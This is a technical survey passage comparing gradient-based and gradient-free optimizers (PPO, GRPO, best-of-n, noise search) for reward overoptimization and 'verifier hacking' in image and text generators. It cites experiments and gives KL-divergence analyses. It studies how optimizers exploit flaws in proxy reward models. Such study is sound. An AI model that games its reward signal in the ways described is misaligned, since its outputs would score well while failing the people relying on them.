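Tighkhorshid and colleagues came closer to isolating the optimizer's effect. They studied distillation, which trains a fast generator (the student) to reproduce in a few denoising steps the image that a slow one (the teacher) makes in many. The student starts with the teacher's weights. For each training example, both models generate an image from the same noise and the same prompt or class label. The reward is the similarity between the two finished images, as measured by frozen neural networks. One version of the reward uses CLIP alone, and the other averages scores from CLIP, DINOv3, the Perception Encoder and LPIPS.

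On ImageNet-64, a set of small labelled pictures, the student used 8 steps and the teacher 256. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the student was a 5-step version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which normally uses 50. PPO and reward backpropagation used the same reward, starting weights, training examples, batch size and budget, which was 3,200 student images on ImageNet-64 and 320 on COCO. Each run trained a small adapter on one A100 GPU. The held-out measure was FID, calculated against real images, where a lower score is better. This table gives its mean and standard deviation across random seeds.

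| Dataset and reward | Untrained student | Backpropagation | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 2.88 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 1.16 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 4.40 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 3.20 |

PPO had the lower FID in all four comparisons. The ImageNet-64 results are less convincing, because the difference with four networks is smaller than the standard deviation of the PPO runs, and the difference with CLIP alone is only 1.2 times the combined spread of the two methods. On COCO, the difference is five times the combined spread with CLIP and about three times with four networks, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it.

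FID may also understate the difference in variety. With four networks on ImageNet-64, the FIDs were close, but coverage was 0.68 after backpropagation and 0.80 after PPO, both above the untrained student's 0.53. Backpropagation did better than PPO on two measures, recall (0.191 against 0.190) and density (0.70 against 0.63), both on COCO with four networks. Density measures how closely real images surround the generated ones.

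On ImageNet-64, the choice of reward mattered more than the choice of optimizer. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran PPO with DINOv3 as the only reward, the average FID was 33.11, barely better than with no training, although results varied widely between seeds. Switching from DINOv3 to CLIP improved FID by about 14 points, while switching from backpropagation to PPO improved it by less than 3.

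### Too much optimization or too little

Backpropagation's worse final FID in the table could mean that it overoptimizes sooner, or that the run hadn't optimized the reward enough.

The COCO run with CLIP looks undertrained. Its final FID was slightly worse than the untrained student's, and recall, coverage and two related measures were all within 5% of their starting values. An overoptimized run can also end near its starting FID if it improves and then gets worse, like the invented curve that rose and then returned to zero. But four other measures would be unlikely to return to their starting values at the same time. Most of the standard distillation methods that Tighkhorshid and colleagues tested on COCO also ended close to the untrained student, with FIDs between 31.60 and 32.04, which suggests that the training budget was small.

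Clark and colleagues used 8,000 images in their small experiments (2,000 updates with four images each), while the COCO run used 320. The speed claim for DRaFT implies that 250 images were enough to raise the aesthetic score considerably, so 320 might be enough in principle. But learning an attractive style that works for every prompt is probably easier than learning to reproduce a particular image in a tenth of the usual steps.

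Several settings may also have held backpropagation back. On ImageNet-64, its learning rate was a third of PPO's (0.0001 against 0.0003), though the rates were equal on COCO. PPO also reused each batch, making 400 updates from its 3,200 ImageNet-64 images. Backpropagation normally needs new images for each update, and at one update per batch of 32 it would have made only 100 updates from the same number of images.

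The backward pass included only as many of the final steps as fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. Truncating the backward pass improved DRaFT, but with 50 denoising steps. In a 5-step student, each step makes a much larger part of the image, so leaving out the early ones could do more harm. A smaller batch might have made truncation unnecessary. According to the AlignProp paper, backpropagation through all 50 steps needed about 15 gigabytes when processing one image at a time and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

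The stopping rule may also have favoured PPO. Tighkhorshid and colleagues knew that PPO's reward keeps rising after quality stops improving, so they used FID on separate examples to fix a training length for each dataset. They applied this length to every method and reported the last checkpoint. PPO was therefore probably near its best when measured, while backpropagation could have been before or past its peak. This is a reasonable way to evaluate PPO as a distillation method, which was the paper's purpose, but it doesn't show how the two optimizers compare at their peaks.

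Tighkhorshid and colleagues do not report the reward that each backpropagation run reached. They publish reward curves only for PPO, along with its final CLIP similarity between student and teacher, which was 0.884 with the CLIP reward on ImageNet-64. If backpropagation had a higher similarity and a worse FID, it would have overoptimized relative to PPO, while a lower similarity would suggest too little training. Without backpropagation's similarity, the ImageNet-64 results are compatible with either explanation. The backpropagation runs also used a deterministic sampler, which is another difference from PPO.

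### Overoptimization in the PPO runs

The paper's clear evidence of overoptimization comes from PPO. In 20-epoch runs with Stable Diffusion, most of the reward gain came in the first ten epochs. For every reward based on image-comparison networks, the reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17. After that it stayed high or kept rising, while the pictures stopped improving. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended one run to 50 epochs, the example image stayed good for a few epochs past the usual stopping point and then deteriorated, with regular artifacts visible by epoch 35.

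At 16 images per epoch, PPO had scored only 560 images by then. Reinforcement learning can evidently damage an image generator after very few reward queries if the reward is easy enough to improve. The count of 560 is rough because it comes from one picture with one random seed.

On ImageNet-64, by contrast, PPO's FID was about 18.5 at epoch 100 and 18 at epoch 200, after 6,400 images. PPO therefore damaged its output within 560 images in one setting but showed no decline after 6,400 in another. The settings differed in the generator, image size, use of a small KL penalty and measure of damage. Even so, a more than tenfold difference with the same optimizer means that a ratio of query counts from one experiment won't transfer to others.

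Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute the artifacts to image changes that don't affect the reward. An ImageNet-64 picture consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). If a network summarizes it in 1,000 numbers, there are at least 11,288 independent directions in which a tiny change to the picture leaves the summary unchanged, to a first approximation. Once the student matches the teacher in the directions that affect the reward, it can drift in the others without lowering it. Combining several networks leaves fewer such directions, which is consistent with the four-network reward having the best average FID on both datasets.

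This damage may be more likely with a score-function gradient. The reward's gradient with respect to the pixels has no component in the undetected directions, so a small step along it would not change the picture in those directions. A noisy estimate from sampled scores does have such components, as in the 1,000-dimensional example, where the estimate pointed mostly in irrelevant directions. Backpropagation can also cause this damage because it changes shared weights, and changing a weight to improve one feature of the picture usually alters others. An optimizer needs an accurate gradient to ruin a picture by finding errors in the reward model, but not to ruin it by drifting.

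### Newer generators tuned on HPS-v2.1

Several methods from each family have now been used to tune the image generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, a successor to HPSv2. ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRTune and LeapAlign use the reward model's gradient, while DanceGRPO, MixGRPO and G2RPO are versions of GRPO. Other reward models score the results. Even with the same generator and proxy, final scores alone may not show which family overoptimizes more.

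Such a table would mix the effect of the optimizer with differences in the sampler and in the kind of image that the reward model scores. The runs may also end at different proxy rewards. In an invented example, a GRPO run ends at 0.36 on HPS-v2.1 with an ImageReward score of 1.4, and a DRaFT-LV run ends at 0.40 with 1.3. DRaFT-LV has the lower held-out score, but it might have scored 1.5 when its proxy reward was 0.36. A fair comparison would need the DRaFT-LV checkpoint at 0.36, and preferably the whole curve for both runs.

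All seven pathwise methods that Wang and colleagues tested on HPSv2.1 finished with higher held-out scores than the untuned model. Using the reward model's gradient therefore doesn't always push held-out scores below their starting level within a normal training run.

Reinforcement learning on preference scores doesn't always avoid the problem either, as Hong and colleagues showed in their Janus-Pro runs. The weaknesses they found in HPS, such as its poor detection of artifacts, don't depend on whether the optimizer can differentiate HPS.

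GRPO can also amplify the reward model's errors because it rescales the rewards for each prompt. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.350, 0.351, 0.352 and 0.355. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO assigns them −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. It would assign the same values if the differences were ten times larger. Late in training, when all the images for a prompt score almost equally well, the remaining differences may be mostly reward model errors, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as it reinforced real improvements earlier. A plain pathwise gradient shrinks when the reward flattens out, but most pathwise runs use Adam, which scales small gradients back up.

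## Gradient ascent and random search on single outputs

Both GRPO and Adam can amplify weak signals late in training, so a comparison of two training runs mixes the effect of the reward model's gradient with much else. A cleaner test keeps the generator frozen and changes only the random noise from which it makes one image. Distilled generators such as SDXL-Turbo and DMD2 turn a noise array $z$ and a prompt into an image in one or a few deterministic steps. The proxy reward is then an ordinary function of the noise,

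$$R(z) = r(G(z))$$

where $G$ is the generator with the prompt held fixed. Gradient ascent and random search can both optimize this function from the same starting distribution. There are no weights to train, and neither method needs to estimate a prompt's usual reward.

The results of this test may not carry over to training. A search over noise can exploit a flaw in the reward model that raises the score for only one prompt and one noise array, whereas a trained generator has to raise the score on many prompts with one set of weights, which favours flaws that raise it across prompts.

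### How the searches work

Random search is best-of-n applied to noise arrays, and $n$ limits how much it can favor rare images. If a certain kind of image makes up a fraction $q$ of the generator's normal output, random search returns one with probability at most $nq$, because at least one of the $n$ draws has to be of that kind. With 400 draws, a flaw that normally appears in one image in a million can appear in at most one selected image in 2,500, however highly the reward model scores it.

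Local search uses earlier results to choose where to look next. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called zero-order search, which generates images from a few noise arrays at a fixed distance from the current one, moves to the array that gave the best image, and repeats. The paper also tests a search over sampling paths, which adds fresh noise to half-finished images, denoises them a little further, scores a prediction of each clean image, and continues with the images that score best.

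Gradient ascent backpropagates the score through the reward model and the generator to the noise, then takes a step:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla R(z)$$

ReNO does this for one-step generators. Direct noise optimization also works with multi-step generators, and it can adjust the noise added at intermediate steps (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026, *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*). ORIGEN adds random noise and a pull towards the origin to each gradient ascent step. With small enough steps and enough time, it samples noise arrays from the reward-tilted distribution, which is proportional to $p_0(z)\,e^{R(z)/\lambda}$, where $p_0$ is the Gaussian starting distribution. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

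Some methods estimate the same direction without derivatives. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce one called ZeNO in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*. In each round, ZeNO makes 16 slightly perturbed copies of the current noise and scores the resulting images. It multiplies each perturbation by its image's score minus the average score, then moves the noise along the mean of these products. This score-function estimate is very noisy. For a linear reward in 16,384 dimensions, the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise array, the estimate from one round would have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the true gradient. If the gradient stayed the same, the sum of the estimates from 200 rounds would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

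*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) presents ZeNOVA, which starts with large perturbations and shrinks them as the search proceeds. ZeNOVA also uses a quarter of its evaluations on new noise arrays, so it is partly a random search. Trust-region noise search, from Schweiger and colleagues, uses the first 20% of its budget on random draws, then perturbs the best 15 or so. It enlarges the search region around a noise array after repeated improvements and shrinks it after repeated failures.

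### Random search against a verifier

In their first experiments, Ma and colleagues used SiT-XL, which generates ImageNet pictures from class labels. The scorer that guided the search, which they call a verifier, was a classifier built on DINO or CLIP. Random search chose among up to 256 images for each label. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score, which rewards recognizable and varied images, kept improving, but FID eventually got worse. Beyond that point, precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, kept rising while recall fell.

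The images therefore looked realistic but covered less of the variety in ImageNet. Ma and colleagues named this "verifier hacking". They attributed it partly to random search, which can pick from the whole noise space and so quickly finds whatever the verifier scores highly. They introduced local search and path search to limit the effect, and both helped to some extent.

Local search lost this advantage when it took larger steps. Those steps gave the best Inception Score of the three sizes that Ma and colleagues tried, but FID began to rise after about 1,000 network evaluations, which is at most 20 images at their usual 50 evaluations per image. None of these searches used the verifier's gradient, so an optimizer can reach a turning point quickly without it.

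Local search gave no clear protection against overoptimization with the text-to-image generator FLUX.1-dev. Ma and colleagues used 200 prompts and a budget of 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 images. They evaluated the results with scorers not used in the search, and also had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade each image from 0 to 100. The local search in this experiment compared two neighbours in each round.

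| Verifier and search | Gemini grade | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 84.29 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 5.79 |
| Aesthetic, random | 86.04 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 6.38 |
| Aesthetic, local | 85.90 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 6.33 |
| CLIPScore, random | 86.15 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 5.68 |
| CLIPScore, local | 85.48 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 5.72 |
| ImageReward, random | 87.09 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 5.81 |
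| ImageReward, local | 86.22 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 5.79 |

Random search and local search lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, by the same amount when used to search for a higher aesthetic score. Random search got the higher Gemini grade with all three verifiers. The main argument for local search is therefore the variety of the ImageNet pictures.

Selecting by aesthetic score was more harmful on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures contain the requested colours, textures and arrangements. Choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score out of 64 lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583. The same search using ImageReward raised it to 0.736, so the choice of verifier determined whether the search helped or hurt.

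Ma and colleagues also combined the three verifiers by averaging their rankings, and measured how the Gemini grade changed with the number of candidates in a random search:

| Candidates | FLUX.1-dev | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 84.29 | 84.67 |
| 4 | 85.17 | 85.62 |
| 16 | 86.42 | 86.27 |
| 64 | 88.08 | 87.55 |

The results show no turning point, and the last fourfold increase in candidates, from 16 to 64, gave the largest gain for both generators. But 64 candidates is a modest amount of optimization, about 3.2 nats by the best-of-n formula. For FLUX.1-dev, most of the improvement came from the grades for originality, emotional resonance and accuracy to the prompt. The grade for visual quality rose only from 93.00 to 93.57, and was slightly higher at 16 candidates than at 64.

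Ma and colleagues argue that search can't cause the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw in training, because the generator's weights don't change and the selected images stay within the distribution it learned. This argument holds for random search, which returns only images the generator could already produce. It is less convincing for gradient ascent, which can reach noise arrays that the starting distribution would almost never produce.

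They also compared gradient ascent with local search on SiT-XL, using the DINO classifier. They estimated that, because of backpropagation, each gradient step took three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. When both methods had equal compute by this estimate, gradient ascent improved faster at first but had no significant advantage as compute increased.

### The same target reward with and without gradients

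The most useful comparison of the two approaches is by Chang and Ye, who optimized ImageReward and PickScore in separate runs, each time using the other as the held-out reward. The two reward models are built on different networks, though both learned from human preferences. The gradient methods ReNO, ORIGEN and MoNO backpropagated through the reward model and generator, while Best-of-K (random search) and ZeNOVA used only reward values.

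These are the changes from the unoptimized generator when ImageReward was the target:

| Method | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore (held out) | DMD2: ImageReward | DMD2: PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | +0.64 | +0.40 | +1.07 | +0.73 |
| ZeNOVA | +0.76 | +0.48 | +1.20 | +0.97 |
| ReNO (gradient) | +0.69 | +0.08 | +0.81 | −0.45 |
| MoNO (gradient) | +0.63 | +0.14 | +0.71 | −0.37 |
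| ORIGEN (gradient) | +0.77 | −1.70 | +0.70 | −1.74 |

On SDXL-Turbo, some of the methods ended at nearly the same proxy reward, so their held-out scores can be compared directly. MoNO and best-of-K reached ImageReward scores of 1.68 and 1.69, but best-of-K raised PickScore almost three times as much. ORIGEN and ZeNOVA reached 1.82 and 1.81, but their PickScores differed by 2.18 points, which is more than best-of-K gained on SDXL-Turbo when it selected for PickScore itself. These methods therefore can't all follow the same curve of held-out reward against proxy reward.

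On DMD2, the gradient methods raised ImageReward less than best-of-K did, and their PickScores were lower than those of both best-of-K and the unoptimized generator. Stopping best-of-K earlier would not reproduce this result, and running it longer seems unlikely to. ORIGEN also lowered the aesthetic score, by 0.86 on SDXL-Turbo and 0.52 on DMD2.

The pattern was different when PickScore was the target:

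| Method | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward (held out) | DMD2: PickScore | DMD2: ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | +1.65 | +0.36 | +1.60 | +0.55 |
| ZeNOVA | +1.92 | +0.50 | +2.19 | +0.57 |
| ReNO (gradient) | +3.57 | +0.24 | +2.95 | +0.20 |
| MoNO (gradient) | +3.09 | +0.24 | +2.70 | +0.02 |
| ORIGEN (gradient) | +2.69 | +0.40 | +1.41 | −0.09 |

ReNO and MoNO now gained far more proxy reward than the methods without gradients, but less held-out reward. All the methods may follow the same curve of held-out reward against proxy reward, with ReNO and MoNO further along it, past the peak. No sampling method reached a comparable PickScore, so we can't tell from the table whether one would also have lost held-out reward by that point. On SDXL-Turbo, ORIGEN beat best-of-K on both scorers, which suggests that following the gradient doesn't always raise proxy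 reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

ZeNOVA evaluated 400 images per prompt when the target was ImageReward and 800 when it was PickScore. Chang and Ye gave each gradient method the same number of updates, with one image per update. Each update also needed a backward pass, so the gradient methods used more compute, perhaps three times as much if the estimate by Ma and colleagues applies. The gradient methods ran on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, while 24 gigabytes was enough for the other methods. Chang and Ye don't give the number of candidates in best-of-K, so its compute is unknown.

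The results also show only the scores at the end of each run, so ReNO could have had a better PickScore after 50 updates than after 400. The scores are averages over 200 prompts, without error bars. The gradient methods were baselines in a paper about a competing method, so their tuning is worth checking.

### How much depends on the gradient method

Two papers that share an author tested ORIGEN with PickScore on SDXL-Turbo and got opposite results. Chang and Ye found that ORIGEN raised PickScore from 21.54 to 24.23. In the ZeNO paper, Kim and colleagues found that it lowered PickScore from 21.65 to 21.50, with four times as many generator calls. Something in the settings must explain the difference, and until someone identifies it, ORIGEN's results are weak evidence about gradients in general.

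Kim and colleagues also tested Ψ-Sampler, another method that uses the reward's gradient in noise space. On SDXL-Turbo it reached a PickScore of 23.35, close to ZeNO's 23.43 and above best-of-n's 23.08. With HPSv3, a newer preference scorer, as the target, Ψ-Sampler scored 14.27, ZeNO 14.19, best-of-n 13.69 and ORIGEN 9.57, slightly below the unoptimized generator's 9.80. The two gradient methods, Ψ-Sampler and ORIGEN, differed by 4.70 points, far more than the 0.08 between Ψ-Sampler and ZeNO. All of these scores are on the target rewards, and without held-out scores they can't show which method overoptimized.

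A small experiment in the same paper shows how gradient ascent can fail to raise even the reward it optimizes. The generator produced points in three clusters, each with a different reward. Under the reward-tilted distribution, the clusters should have had probabilities of 0.14, 0.67 and 0.19. ZeNO gave 0.14, 0.70 and 0.16. Gradient updates gave 0.41, 0.38 and 0.20, and the average reward was lower than with no optimization. The gradient pointed many samples towards a nearby cluster with a poor reward, and larger steps helped only slightly.

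Random search doesn't get stuck in this way, but it stops finding improvements. In a test on one GPU with PickScore as the target, best-of-n had reached 23.20 after 200 seconds and was no higher after 300 seconds, while ZeNO had reached 23.52 by then.

Backpropagating through a long sampling chain is also slow. Schweiger and colleagues optimized ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. OC-Flow, a gradient method, raised the score from −0.16 to 0.42 in 335 seconds per prompt, using 25 gigabytes of memory. Random search over 400 images reached 1.44 in 208 seconds with 16 gigabytes, and trust-region noise search reached 1.62 in 227 seconds. Using the gradient made optimization slower over these run times, but OC-Flow took only 15 optimization steps, so it had probably not finished optimizing and might have caught up with more time.

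When Schweiger and colleagues generated small molecules, they aimed to minimize the average distance from three or six requested chemical properties, as estimated by neural networks. As a separate measure of quality, they recorded the percentage of molecules that were chemically stable, which no method optimized.

| Method | Distance, 3 properties | Distance, 6 properties | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
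| No optimization | 1.21 | 1.15 | 88.3% |
| OC-Flow (gradient) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Random search | 0.47 | 0.62 | 84.2% |
| Local search | 0.43 | 0.59 | 84.4% |
| Trust-region search | 0.39 | 0.55 | 85.7% |

OC-Flow reduced stability by 20 percentage points while achieving about half of random search's improvement on three properties. As with ImageReward on DMD2, the gradient method did more damage and improved its target less. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the property predictors conflicted, and that OC-Flow drifted towards molecules unlike those in the training data despite its regularization. OC-Flow took only five steps with L-BFGS, an optimizer that can make large moves. Smaller steps might have preserved more stability, but the experiment didn't test them.

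### Keeping the noise typical

The generator learned to turn Gaussian noise into images, so it may fail on an array that doesn't look like Gaussian noise. The simplest check is the array's Euclidean length. In $d$ dimensions, the length of a Gaussian array is close to $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. For $d = 16{,}384$, the typical length is 128, and an array 10% longer is 18 standard deviations above that.

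Gradient methods therefore constrain the noise. Ma and colleagues rescaled it to its normal length after each gradient step. ReNO penalizes unusual lengths, MoNO moves the noise along the surface of a sphere, and ORIGEN pulls it towards the origin.

Noisy gradient estimates make such a constraint even more necessary. In high dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the current array, so it nearly always makes the array longer. Chang and Ye replaced the true gradient of PickScore with an estimate from a few samples, and found that the noise drifted from its normal length and the image degraded severely. They also removed ZeNOVA's components one at a time. After they had removed the random draws and the shrinking perturbations, removing the separate control of length and direction lowered its ImageReward score on SDXL-Turbo from 1.70 to 1.40. Kim and colleagues saw a smaller effect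 when they stopped rescaling in ZeNO, with PickScore falling from 23.43 to 23.01.

Trust-region search has a similar limit. Schweiger and colleagues found that images became visibly noisy when the region around a noise array was wider than about 1.6, but that widths of up to 6.4 were safe if the search changed only 5% of the coordinates. A change drawn uniformly from a region of width $\ell$ has variance $\ell^2/12$. A width of 1.6 in all coordinates therefore makes the array about 10% longer, and a width of 6.4 in 5% of them makes it about 8% longer. These increases are similar, which suggests that the limit depends on the total change in length.

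In these ablations the target reward fell along with image quality, so the damage wasn't overoptimization. A developer watching only the proxy reward would have noticed the damage. An array of normal length that produces a high score and a bad image is more worrying.

An optimizer can keep the noise array at a normal length and still move it towards unusual patterns. For example, the array in which every entry is 1 has a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$ but contains no randomness. All three gradient methods in Chang and Ye's comparison had some protection against abnormal lengths, yet all three lost PickScore on DMD2 when they optimized ImageReward. Chang and Ye attribute these losses to reward hacking, but they don't report whether the optimized noise had unusual patterns. The losses could therefore come from errors in how ImageReward scores ordinary images, or from the generator's response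 to unusual noise, which ImageReward failed to penalize.

### Relaxed inputs in text

With text, gradient ascent can raise a score without improving the output in another way. A diffusion language model fills in many tokens at once, and it computes a probability for each possible token at each position before choosing. A gradient method can't differentiate through the choice, but it can give the reward model an average of the token embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent tokens), weighted by their probabilities. The score is then a smooth function of the probabilities.

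But such averages never appeared in the reward model's training data. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with embeddings of −1 and 1, and the reward for an input $e$ is $1 - e^2$. Either token scores 0. If the model gives the second token a probability of 0.8, the average embedding is 0.6 and the score is 0.64. Gradient ascent moves the probability towards 0.5, where the average is 0 and the score is 1. The decoded text will contain one of the two tokens, so its score is still 0.

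This error can't occur in best-of-n, which scores the decoded text. It also isn't overoptimization in the usual sense, because the proxy reward of the actual output hasn't risen. If researchers plotted the relaxed score as the proxy reward, the gradient method would appear to gain reward with no improvement in quality, and they would wrongly count this as early exploitation of the reward model. Comparisons should therefore use the proxy reward of the final text for both methods.

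## Whether KL divergence can serve as a common budget

KL divergence measures how far an optimizer moved the generator's outputs to achieve its gain in proxy reward. Researchers therefore often treat divergence as a budget, either capping it or comparing methods at the same number of nats. The comparison is fair only if the divergence can be calculated for every optimizer and equal divergences carry similar risks of overoptimization.

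### What best-of-n costs

Best-of-n has the simplest account. Replace each output's score with its rank $u$, the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower. If ties never happen, the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Best-of-n thus multiplies the probability of an output with rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=4$, the top output becomes four times as likely and the median output half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

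$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

The calculation uses only ranks, so the result is the same for every reward model without ties. Preference scorers for images meet this condition for practical purposes because their scores vary continuously. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact when no two outputs share a score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker assumptions.

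Text can produce ties because a language model can give the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula can then greatly overstate the divergence. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

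The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is right to within 0.02 nats at $n=100$, but the bound rises to 2 nats at $n=1{,}000$. Long answers are usually far less likely than one in a million, but short factual ones aren't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overestimated the KL divergence at about $n=20$. They propose an estimate that also uses $\varepsilon$, the original model's probability of giving the answer that best-of-n selected. For large $n$ this estimate levels off at $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the KL divergence from the original model to one that always gives that answer.

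The formula can only overstate the divergence, so best-of-n does at least as well per nat as published curves suggest. Correcting any overstatement would widen the gap that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO.

### Three optimizers with a Gaussian output

The linear example used to compare gradient estimators also shows how much the reward can rise per nat of KL divergence. Its reward is invented, and real reward models are neither linear nor Gaussian. The output is $x = \theta + \varepsilon$ in 1,000 dimensions, where $\varepsilon$ is unit Gaussian noise and $\theta$ starts at zero. The proxy reward is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1, so it starts with a standard deviation of 1.

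Suppose that an optimizer moves the mean a distance $\delta$ along $w$. The average reward rises by $\delta$. The log-ratio of the new density to the old one is $\delta\,w\cdot x - \delta^2/2$, and its average under the new distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \delta^2 - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

With 10 nats, the shift raises the reward by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$, and the best of 60,000 standard normal draws averages about 4.3, so the two methods gain nearly the same reward per nat. Mroueh proves that a policy at divergence $D$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$ if the reward's tails under the starting model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The shift reaches this limit exactly, so no other method could do much better than either one.

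The methods differ in how much KL divergence they can reach. A shift of 20 corresponds to 200 nats, and a pathwise optimizer that moves 0.4 per update reaches it in 50 updates. Best-of-n would need about $e^{201}$ draws, or roughly $10^{87}$, to reach 200 nats.

A score-function optimizer pays more for the same reward. With a batch of 100, the variance of its gradient estimate is about 10, while the true gradient has length 1. After $T$ updates with step size $\eta$, the true gradient has moved the mean a distance $\eta T$ along $w$. The errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the expected squared distance from the start is

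$$\eta^2\left(T^2 + 10T\right)$$

At $T=10$ the two terms are equal, so the score-function run uses about 20 nats for an expected gain of 4.5, while the pathwise run uses 10 nats. Almost all of the extra divergence is in directions that don't affect the proxy reward. This extra divergence depends on the total number of samples, which is 1,000 here. With 10,000 samples, it would fall to a tenth of the pathwise run's divergence.

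In this formula, consistent movement makes the divergence grow with the square of the number of updates, while independent errors make it grow in proportion to that number. Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth in their PPO runs, which suggests that most of the divergence came from consistent movement, though some of that movement may have been irrelevant to the reward. This evidence is weak because the formula describes a Gaussian with a movable mean, and a language model isn't one.

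### The turning point on each scale

The true reward includes a quadratic penalty that the proxy omits, which makes overoptimization possible. In one version the true reward is $w\cdot x - (w\cdot x)^2/8$, so it falls when the proxy score gets very high. In the other it is $w\cdot x - |x|^2/8$, so movement in any direction is penalized. The step size is 0.4. This table shows where average true reward peaks.

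| Penalty | Optimizer | Optimization at the peak | Proxy gain | KL divergence (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $w$ only | Pathwise | 10 updates | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Along $w$ only | Score-function | 10 updates | 4.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| Along $w$ only | Best-of-n | 20,000 draws | 4.0 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| All directions | Pathwise | 10 updates | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| All directions | Score-function | 5 updates | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
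| All directions | Best-of-n | 20,000 draws | 4.0 | 8.9 | 2.1 |

With the penalty along $w$ only, both optimizers peak at the same proxy reward and the same quality. The score-function optimizer looks twice as resistant to overoptimization when measured in nats only because its KL divergence includes harmless drift. With the penalty in all directions, that drift lowers quality. The score-function optimizer then peaks sooner than the pathwise one on every scale in the table, at a quarter of the quality, although it has no access to the gradient. Cutting its step size to a tenth moves the peak to 95 updates and raises the true gain to 1.8, because the longer run averages over more samples.

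Two methods can also have the same KL divergence but produce rare outputs at very different rates. Before optimization, about one output in a billion has a proxy reward above 6. The 10-nat shift raises that share to 6%, while best-of-60,000 raises it to only 0.006%, since best-of-n can't make any kind of output more than $n$ times as likely. If the reward model's worst errors are among outputs that the starting model almost never produces, the shift is far more exposed to them than best-of-n, at the same divergence and nearly the same average reward. The shifted Gaussian is exactly the reward-tilted distribution, so perfect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce it too. The difference therefore doesn't come from using the gradient.

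### Sampling paths and finished images

In a diffusion model, it isn't obvious which divergence to calculate. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion with a policy gradient in *DPOK*. They wanted to penalize the divergence between distributions of finished images, but the probability of a finished image is intractable, as in DDPO. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps is an upper bound on this divergence, and penalized that sum instead. For a Gaussian step with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by $\sigma^2$ (*Reward Score Matching*, 2026).

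The sum of the per-step divergences can be much higher than the divergence between outputs. Suppose the starting model draws $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution, then adds independent standard normal noise to get the output $x_0$. A tuned model adds 3 to the mean at the first step and subtracts 3 at the second. Its outputs have the same distribution as the starting model's, so the divergence between outputs is zero. Each step contributes $3^2/2$ nats, however, so the divergence over paths is 9 nats.

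The relation between the two quantities is exact:

$$D_{\text{path}} = D_{\text{image}} + \text{average divergence over paths to the same image}$$

The last term is zero only if the tuned model reaches each image by the same paths, with the same relative probabilities, as the starting model. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this case in a proof, where reweighting whole paths by their final image alone makes the path divergence equal the image divergence.

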